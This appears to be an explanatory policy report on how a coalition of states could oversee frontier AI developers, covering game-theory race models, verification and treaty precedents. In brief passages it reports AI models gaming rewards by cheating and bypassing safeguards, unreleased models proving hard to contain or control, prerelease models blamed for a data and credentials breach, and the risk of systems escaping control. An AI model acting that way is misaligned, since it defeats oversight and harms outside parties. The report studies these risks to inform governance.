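# International oversight of frontier AI by a coalition of states, and what small countries can contribute

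## What overseeing frontier AI would involve

International oversight of frontier AI would mean several governments jointly supervising the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Only a handful of companies do so, nearly all of them in the United States and China, but the effects reach every country. Outside the European Union, which has binding rules for its own market, governments have so far cooperated mainly through declarations, scientific reports and voluntary testing. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed to go further. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. Whether states can supervise these companies together, and what a country without a leading AI company could contribute,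 depends first on what there is to supervise.

### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract, work on a mathematical proof and operate a computer, whereas older AI programs each did one job. A model that led the field two years ago is ordinary now, so any rule for frontier models needs a way to be updated as models improve. Frontier developers are the companies and laboratories that train frontier models.

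A developer first trains the model in data centres full of specialised chips. It runs huge quantities of text, code and images through the model and adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, until the model predicts well what comes next. In a further phase, called reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks and rewards success. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 2026) lists reinforcement learning among the techniques behind recent rapid gains. Reinforcement learning is also a hazard, because a more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing its safeguards.

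Once a model works, the developer's staff can use it for tasks such as writing code and AI research, including work on the model's successor. Testing overlaps with this internal use. The developer's teams, and sometimes outsiders, look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for signs that the model deceives people or ignores instructions. Release comes last and is optional. The developer may sell access while keeping the model on its own computers, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which cannot be undone.

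Few organisations can afford all this. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, cites a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that a single future training run could require $100 billion of capital. The developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Computing power is also concentrated in these two countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries.

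Two companies elsewhere train their own general-purpose models and have some international standing: Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. France invited Mistral's executives to the G7 summit in June 2026, along with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But neither Mistral nor Cohere competes with the American leaders on the most capable models. Britain is an awkward case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

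### Development and products

Oversight of AI development starts before a product is released. It covers training runs, the security of the weights, the tests a developer performs, and the ways its staff use a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Laws usually regulate a technology later, once it is a product that people use. The G7 leaders were also dealing with products when they called in June for AI systems suited to the user's age, with chatbots that adjust their language for children.

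The distinction matters because the best models are not always the ones on sale. In November 2026 Mills reported, from more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had proved difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees reportedly no longer believed that the companies could release them safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge how large the gap is or how badly the tests went. But there is no doubt that stronger unreleased models exist, because an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

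Models can also cause harm before release. Mills blamed unreleased models for a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, one participant attributed a breach of Hugging Face's data and credentials to OpenAI researchers testing prerelease models. On either account, an outside company was harmed before there was a product to regulate.

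A law that applies only from release would not cover a model that a company keeps internal, and a strict one could give the company a reason not to release its best system. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Outsiders have few ways to check either statement. Participants in the July discussion complained that they could see little of how laboratories manage risk internally, beyond the documents the companies choose to publish.

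### The four tasks of oversight

Overseeing development consists of four tasks: setting standards, obtaining information, verifying it and enforcing compliance. Governments already do some of each, mostly alone, and the clearest examples are American.

Setting standards means deciding what developers must do or avoid. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. If states adopt such standards without attaching a legal penalty, the standards will be soft law, like most of the principles and declarations that international bodies have produced on AI.

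A government needs developers to disclose what they are building and what has gone wrong. California's law SB 53, for example, provides for reports on safety incidents in four categories of risk. California and New York have worked together on defining an incident, because reports are hard to compare if they use different definitions.

Verification means outsiders checking that a developer or a state does what it says. One form is pre-deployment testing, which examines a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment, and it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. This testing depends on the developers' consent. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government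 up to 30 days with a model before release. The order does not mention testing, as Tanner and colleagues pointed out, and it explicitly creates no licence or permit requirement.

Compelling compliance means making a developer act when it would rather not. In the same month the US government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced access to Mythos for governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). The government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, and later lifted both restrictions. These restrictions governed who could use a model rather than how a company trains one, but they showed that a government with jurisdiction over the developers can make them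 comply quickly.

A scheme can include only some of these tasks. Burnham has proposed four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. These cover standards, information and verification. But Burnham only asks companies to be transparent, and the announcement includes no consequence for refusing.

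Funding also limits the work. When Britain founded its institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years. Chatham House estimated that the major private laboratories spend more than that in a week. The latest British budget added £500 million, but that must also cover cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

### Three possible coalitions

A coalition of states that agree to oversee frontier AI together could include all states, a smaller group with the United States and China, or a group without them.

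The UN is the model for a coalition of all states. In July 2026 it brought its 193 member states together in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A universal body gives a voice to countries that will be affected by AI but will not build it. However, all its members have to agree on the wording of its texts, and Chatham House warned that consensus at the UN tends towards the lowest common denominator.

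A group that includes the United States and China could reach nearly every frontier developer through the developer's own government. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argued that Burnham's G20 plan needs both countries' support. Both have already endorsed a common text, the Delhi Declaration from a February 2026 AI summit in India (Brookings, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*). Enforceable commitments would be harder to agree. According to Chatham House, the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home if it chose, and China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes.

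A coalition without the United States and China would avoid those objections, but it would have almost no frontier developers under its own law. It would have to influence them from outside, for example through the markets they sell to or the supplies they need. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful degree of technological independence. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports growing interest in trying. IIP Vienna's *Beyond Great Powers* (2026) describes a more general call by Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, for coalitions that form issue by issue among partners with enough common ground to act.

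Some existing groups include the United States or China, but not both. The American-led Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit and concentrates on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which speakers at the July discussion thought involved a lot of display but few clear commitments.

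### Middle powers, small countries and the bodies they can join

A middle power, such as Canada or Germany, is a state with substantial economic or diplomatic influence but no leading frontier developer. A small country, such as Norway, Singapore, Estonia or Rwanda, has a small population and few diplomats and specialists. Small countries may be rich or poor, and Norway and Singapore are among the richest in the world.

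For a number, the usual reference is the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the UN. Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde founded it in 1992, and it now has 108 members, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Small States*. The forum's working definition is a population of 10 million or less, as Lupel and Mälksoo (2019), in *A Necessary Voice*, explained. Diplomats do not hold to it rigidly, Lupel and Mälksoo added, and Rwanda belongs to the forum with some 14 million people. States with fewer than 10 million people make up the majority of the UN's members, a point that Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) has used to argue for more seats for them on the Security Council. For AI diplomacy the size of the population probably matters less than the size of the foreign ministry, since a country with few specialists cannot follow every forum that deals with the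 subject. The main ones are these:

- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, adopted principles for AI in 2019.
- The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) brings governments and experts together on practical projects, and now works within the OECD.
- The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, which has a framework for developers to report on how they manage risk.
- The G20 includes both the United States and China.
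- The UN has a 40-member scientific panel, which assesses evidence and declines to recommend policy, and the Global Dialogue, which meets next in New York in May 2027.
- An international network of government testing institutes, the British and American ones among them, works on shared methods of evaluating models.

### Why governments disagree about joint oversight

Britain's case for joint action starts from the danger of losing control of AI. Burnham's office said that AI may be approaching a point where it improves itself without human direction, in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. The AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global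 action* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a global governance system, and China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported. In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, however, governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

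"We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi in February, arguing that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies and centralised control (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, argued in June that governments should approach AI through opportunity and not primarily through restriction (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The United States objects more to international authority than to rules as such. In his New Delhi speech, Brookings noted, Kratsios also called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a necessity and described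 work with Congress on a national one.

Countries that depend on foreign models also hold back because they worry about access to frontier technology, though their governments seldom say so publicly. Chatham House found in March 2026 that this worry had reduced middle powers' appetite for strict governance. Three months later, Washington cut off foreign access to Mythos.

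## What theory says about states acting together

A government that restrains its own AI developers bears the burden itself, while every country benefits from safer technology. If its rivals carry on, it may also lose its lead. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when self-interested states would restrain their developers anyway. Its models leave out most of politics, and their numbers are mostly illustrative, but they help identify which facts an agreement depends on.

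### A game between two states

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, models two equal countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or to race. Racing means putting speed before safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one races, the other's chance drops to x. If at least one country races, both suffer an expected damage c.

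Suppose winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that holds back against a racing rival wins a quarter of the time. If both countries hold back, each can expect 6. If only one races, it can expect 8 minus the damage, and its rival can expect 4 minus the damage. If both race, each can expect 6 minus the damage. The table gives one country's payoff for a damage of 1 and a damage of 3.

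| | Damage 1, rival holds back | Damage 1, rival races | Damage 3, rival holds back | Damage 3, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Race | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

With a damage of 1, a country does better to race whether its rival holds back (7 against 6) or races (5 against 3). Both countries therefore race and get 5 each, although they would have had 6 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. With a damage of 3, a country does better to hold back if its rival does (6 against 5) and to race if its rival races (3 against 1). It is then stable for both to hold back or for both to race, and the countries' problem is whether they trust each other. This is a coordination game, or a stag hunt.

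In general, racing is always the better choice when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, which in this example means a damage below 2. Which game the states are in therefore depends on how much better it is to come first than second, how far cutting safety improves the chance of winning, and how much harm a race does to everyone, including the winner. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, expresses the third factor as a probability of disaster. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a 10 per cent chance of disaster if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and at 50 per cent if the two are equally large.

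People who want to race and people who want an agreement often disagree about these quantities without saying so. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the racers' own assumptions are reasons not to race. If superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would let its owner defeat any army, then losing control of it would be just as dangerous, and a rival would have reason to attack before the project was finished. The paper concludes that states face a problem of trust.

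*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result: when the winner gains a lot and second place is worth little, players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. The table shows part of the reason. Once the rival is racing, the damage happens anyway, so joining in improves a country's payoff by 2 whether the damage is 1 or 3. A larger disaster makes mutual restraint more attractive, but in this model it never gives a state reason to hold back alone.

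That changes if a state's own caution reduces the danger even when its rival races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the risk of losing control depends on how careful the winner was, and sets it at 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. If the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8. When one state is clearly ahead, it may pause while the weaker state races in the hope of overtaking it.

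Roussel and colleagues took the 15 per cent figure from surveys of AI researchers, whose results vary widely. They also treated each state as a single actor that decides once, and acknowledged that a government facing an election may not behave that way.

### Repeated play and verification

Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again in every round until one of them reaches AGI. If both know in advance how many rounds there will be, neither has reason to hold back in the last round, so neither has reason to in the round before, and so on back to the first. If they do not know, each can threaten to race in every later round once the other has raced. Suppose the damage is 1, as in the table, and AI brings in no income before AGI arrives. A country that breaks the agreement then gains 1 if AGI arrives in that round (7 instead of 6) and loses 1 if it arrives later (5 instead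 of 6). The threat therefore works only while the chance of AGI in a given round is below 50 per cent, and agreements get harder to keep as AGI gets closer. Slow detection also makes them harder to keep, because a country that cheats has more time to reach AGI before the other retaliates.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculated how likely detection must be to deter countries from cheating on a pause. In his example, the outcome is worth 2.5 to each country if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly and succeeds gets 3.2, and one that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. If a cheating country is caught in time, both countries race and it gets 1.0. At those values, cheating has no expected advantage once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 per cent. Inspectors would not have to catch every violation, but at 32 per cent a country that cheated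 anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

The time available for catching a violation also shrinks during a pause, because chips keep accumulating and a secret programme that starts later runs faster. In Gan's scenario, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start of the agreement but only 5.7 months after two years. Monitoring has to become more intensive to compensate, and after almost 19 months it costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the price of monitoring delays that point to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Rivals with equal computing power would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring at the outset.

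These dates depend on values that Gan chose, so they are not forecasts. He wrote that no evidence guides the values he gave to survival and to control. He also chose the figure for the resources that inspections use up, and left out the security risk of opening one's data centres to a rival. Mutual racing remains a stable outcome in his model, however good the inspectors are.

The type of agreement affects what a state can gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements that rely on verification with agreements that build the rules into the chips themselves. States could abandon agreements that rely on verification more suddenly. But with rules built into the chips, according to the paper, a state that had secretly learned to get around the restrictions could build a longer lead, because the other side would need time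 to remove them from its own chips.

### More competitors and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI works. At an enmity of 1, the team considers this as bad as a disaster. The teams settle on safety levels that none of them can gain by changing alone.

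With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more teams usually mean more danger. A team with many competitors probably will not win, so it has little reason to avoid a risk that matters only if it wins. A larger field can be safer when capability counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then unlikely to be a weak team that gambled on safety. A middle power that funds its own frontier developer to escape dependence adds a team to the race, which would usually increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues instead recommended merging teams and building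 trust between them.

Information adds to the danger because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut safety. The teams in this model race only once and cannot make agreements, so this result does not necessarily weaken the case for verification. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each see whether the other has stopped and respond. If each firm would immediately see the other stop, both stop by a definite point. If detection is slow, endless racing can become self-enforcing, which makes disaster certain. But faster detection does not always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

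*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms are in danger whenever the best AI model is ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is moderate, racing and slowing down ("pacing") are both stable, and when it is high, only pacing is. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal AI models for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits, so the results probably understate how much restraint a government would want.

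Together, these models suggest that restraint depends partly on what outsiders are told. Evidence that a rival is keeping to an agreed limit supports restraint, but a ranking of who is ahead may weaken it, at least among competitors with no agreement.

### Why stable coalitions tend to be small

No third party can enforce an agreement among many countries, a further problem that economists have studied mostly in environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) reasons that a treaty without an enforcer lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

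The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has published a worked example of Barrett's model with ten identical countries. Each country pays for its own pollution cuts, and all of them benefit from the total cut. Members choose the cuts that are best for the group, while outsiders choose what is best for themselves.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
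| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

A third country gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, so it loses nothing by joining. A fourth would get 5,600 as a member but 6,200 as an outsider, so the coalition stops at three. A coalition of that size achieves only about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

The only punishment for leaving is that the remaining members do somewhat less. In a large group, one departure hardly changes what is worthwhile for the others, so the punishment is mild. Meanwhile, the more a treaty demands, the more a country saves by quitting. In one variant that FAO described, many countries sign only if full cooperation would improve little on having no treaty. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable coalition can include anywhere from none of the countries to all of them.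 Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, noted that the consensus about small coalitions rests on particular examples of this sort. Barrett's result is best read as a warning about large and demanding treaties rather than a law about their size.

A minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only once enough countries have joined, can help. Suppose the treaty requires all ten. If one country refuses, the treaty fails and that country gets 3,800, not the 32,600 it would otherwise have collected from the efforts of the other nine. It does better to join and receive 20,000. *Earth stewardship*, drawing on Barrett, describes this kind of condition as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

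The threat works only if the other nine are willing to give up when the last country refuses to join. This is difficult because they would earn 16,600 each by going ahead without it, instead of 3,800, and the country holding out knows this. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* notes that conditional promises are just cheap talk if countries are free to go back on them. For AI, the clause would also have to name the countries that matter, because a treaty that took effect after any thirty ratifications could enter into force without covering a single leading developer.

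### Clubs that penalise outsiders

The economist William Nordhaus blamed the failure of the Kyoto Protocol on free riders. "There were no penalties for dropping out," he said in a lecture reported in IIASA's *A new model for climate treaties* (2014). He proposed instead a club whose members penalise countries that stay out. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he found that without such penalties the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little, whereas small trade penalties could hold a large coalition together. An earlier treaty, the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer, succeeded partly because its members threatened to restrict trade with non-members.

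The penalty needed depends on what the club asks. In FAO's example, a penalty of just over 600 would persuade a fourth country to join, but keeping all ten in would take more than 12,600, because the tenth would gain 12,600 by leaving. Clubs can also offer rewards. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes paying members back as they meet their targets, and lists three separate incentives a treaty needs: to join with a serious commitment, to stay, and to comply.

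### A coalition without the United States and China

In Barrett's model every member contributes by restraining itself. A coalition without the United States and China would have almost no frontier developers to restrain. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* similarly argues that climate talks would benefit from negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters, but not from splitting the UN into smaller groups. By that reasoning, an agreement among middle powers and small countries to limit their own training runs would do almost nothing to reduce the danger.

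Such a coalition could still change the two states' incentives by penalizing racing. In the two-state example with a damage of 1, a penalty of more than 1 on any state that races would make mutual restraint stable, because racing alone would bring less than 6. A penalty of more than 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. The penalty would have to affect both states, because hurting only one would hold that state back and help the other.

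Members would also be tempted to let others penalise a racing state. A country that kept trading normally with that state would avoid the cost of penalising it and still benefit from the added safety. It would also be less likely to lose access to that state's models, as foreign customers of Anthropic did in June 2026. Whether the coalition has enough to withhold depends on its markets and its place in the chip supply chain.

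Setting standards is the one task of the four that coalition members can do without anyone else's consent. They can agree on what counts as a dangerous ability or a serious incident, and apply those definitions to models sold on their territory. They can require information as a condition of sale, and verify it for models they are able to test. For models that a company keeps internal, they depend on the developer or its government for access. Even so, verification may be where they could contribute most. If the United States and China would each hold back on condition that the other did, each would need assurance that the other was doing so, and both might accept inspectors from countries outside the race. Both governments would have to invite the inspectors, and neither has done so. The coalition could compel compliance only through penalties.

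### The case against multilateral oversight

Critics can also use several of these models. Their first complaint is that treaties are slow. About 150 countries signed the climate and biodiversity conventions of 1992, and more than twenty years later IIASA quoted Nordhaus as saying that international approaches to climate change had "basically failed". Governments have less time to act on AI. In Gan's scenario, a rule requiring violations to be detected within a year is adequate at the start of a pause, but a secret programme launched twelve months later would need less than nine months to catch up. The rule could be out of date again by the time diplomats had renegotiated it.

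Supporters reply that states do not have to begin with a comprehensive treaty. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where governments started with narrow, practical measures and built on them. For AI, these measures could be a shared list of extreme risks, testing before release and a duty to report serious incidents within about 72 hours. The argument is good for standards and information but weaker for compelling a developer to stop a training run, because no government is likely to accept that as a technical detail.

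Barrett's work gives some support to the complaint about lowest-common-denominator rules, since a treaty can often attract many members only if it requires little of them. The usual defence, that governments already agree on the worst dangers, does not fully answer this complaint, because states can agree on a list of dangers without agreeing on any limit that would require them to give something up. GCSP lists four such dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that escape control. A smaller group could adopt stricter rules and penalise outsiders, as Nordhaus proposed, but only if it had the leverage.

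Another objection is that incumbents would capture the system. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Large companies can afford audits that would ruin a newcomer, and they employ many of the people who know how to design the tests. Regulators might even welcome a smaller field, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues a race with fewer teams is usually safer. One remedy is to apply the rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. GCSP describes an emerging consensus around 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used in training. This threshold would spare small companies, but not a challenger about to catch up with the leaders, which is the competitor incumbents have most reason to fear. Publicly funded testers would address the problem more directly,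 since the rules would depend less on the incumbents' expertise.

The most influential objection in Washington is that restraint rewards whoever stays out. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which said that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and cited a plan by Alibaba's head to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. Gan's results partly support this objection. In his scenario, a domestic limit on risk cuts the leading country's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent but raises the global chance from 80 to 97 per cent, because a less careful follower catches up at the most dangerous stage.

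The objection applies to restraint by one side, however. In the same scenario, a two-year pause by both countries lowers the global risk from 80 to 7 per cent, provided that the first country to finish can then end the danger from the other's programme. If both programmes run to completion, the risk falls only to 79 per cent, so the benefit depends almost entirely on that assumption. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race as well. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, found that risks which accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

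A body strong enough to stop any developer would itself hold enormous power. It would know every laboratory's secrets and have no competitor, and voters could not remove its leaders. If one government came to dominate it, other countries would have no alternative. Katzke and Futerman replied that a race also concentrates power, because a national project has to move fast and in secret, and whoever controlled a successful superintelligence would have unprecedented power at home. But the danger of a race does not make a global authority safe. It would be safer to limit what such a body may do, for example by letting it inspect and report while national governments keep the power to compel developers. The drawback is that the inspectors could not stop a government determined to continue development.

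## Earlier international bodies and the proposals modelled on them

Four existing international regimes serve as precedents for AI. In each, a central body inspects or reports, while states keep the power to compel compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how governments supervise their airlines. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

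| | Standards | Information | Verification | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A treaty bars most members from acquiring nuclear weapons | Governments declare their nuclear material and sites | Inspectors visit the sites | The agency refers violations to the UN Security Council |
| ICAO | Minimum safety rules for all countries | Governments answer questions about their oversight | Auditors examine governments, not airlines | National regulators ban airlines from countries that fail |
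| FATF | 40 recommendations | Governments describe their laws and results | Evaluators judge both | Public lists warn banks and other governments |
| Montreal Protocol | A timetable for ending production | Governments report production and trade each year | Mostly self-reporting, though scientists can measure the gases in the air | Members restrict trade with non-members |

### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

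The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, has 191 parties. Those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

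Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked what a government had declared. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it was working towards a bomb at undeclared sites while inspectors visited the declared ones. The IAEA learned how far the programme had gone only after the Gulf War. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the agency then began to consider intelligence supplied by governments, but kept its own ability to judge whether the material was true. To protect the governments' sources, it let only a few staff see the intelligence and had them sign nondisclosure agreements. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places in states that choose to accept it.

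Inspections could not stop countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from building nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel built them without ever signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can only turn to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Countries that sell nuclear equipment also apply some pressure through a joint export-control group, whose members try to stop a buyer refused by one of them from buying from another. Taiwan, which is not a party to the treaty, accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

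### Aviation, money laundering and the ozone layer

ICAO publishes how well each government complies with its standards, but it cannot ground an aircraft, and national regulators decide how to respond. The US Federal Aviation Administration does its own checks of whether countries meet ICAO standards and can bar airlines from the United States if their country fails. The European Union has a similar policy, and China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet the ICAO minimum. A government that neglects safety oversight therefore risks its airlines' access to the largest markets. National regulators can also act within days. In 2015 Britain stopped all flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh after an airliner that had taken off there crashed in the Sinai desert.

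Countries that fail an audit can get help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Trager and colleagues pointed out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had risen many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for part of that improvement, so the figures do not measure what the audits achieved.

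The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 without a treaty. Its evaluators examine whether a country has the right laws against money laundering and whether those laws achieve 11 defined results. Countries that do badly go on a "grey" or "black" list, and banks treat business with them as riskier, which makes it slower and more expensive. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), many states that are not full members follow the standards anyway because they consider it in their interest. The share of countries in compliance rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. It is much harder to tell whether less money is being laundered, since launderers hide it. It could be just as hard to tell whether compliance on paper with an AI regime had made development safer.

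The Montreal Protocol itself puts pressure on non-members. Article 4 bans members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members and restricts imports of products that contain them, such as refrigerators. A non-member could be exempted if it proved it was meeting the same limits, so a country had to meet them to keep this trade with members, whether or not it signed. Richer members also paid much of the cost for poorer ones and gave them later deadlines, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. The world has phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article on why other environmental treaties have failed.

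A 2022 review of 224 studies, which Trager and colleagues cited, found that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to make treaties in other areas more effective. This fits the aviation, finance and ozone regimes, where outsiders complied because they would otherwise have lost business. But in all three, the United States was one of the countries threatening that loss.

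### Four institutions for AI

Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, sorted the possible bodies for AI into four types in July 2023:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need for safety work, on the pattern of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.
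- A Frontier AI Collaborative would build or buy advanced AI for countries that cannot develop it, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, supplies vaccines.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.

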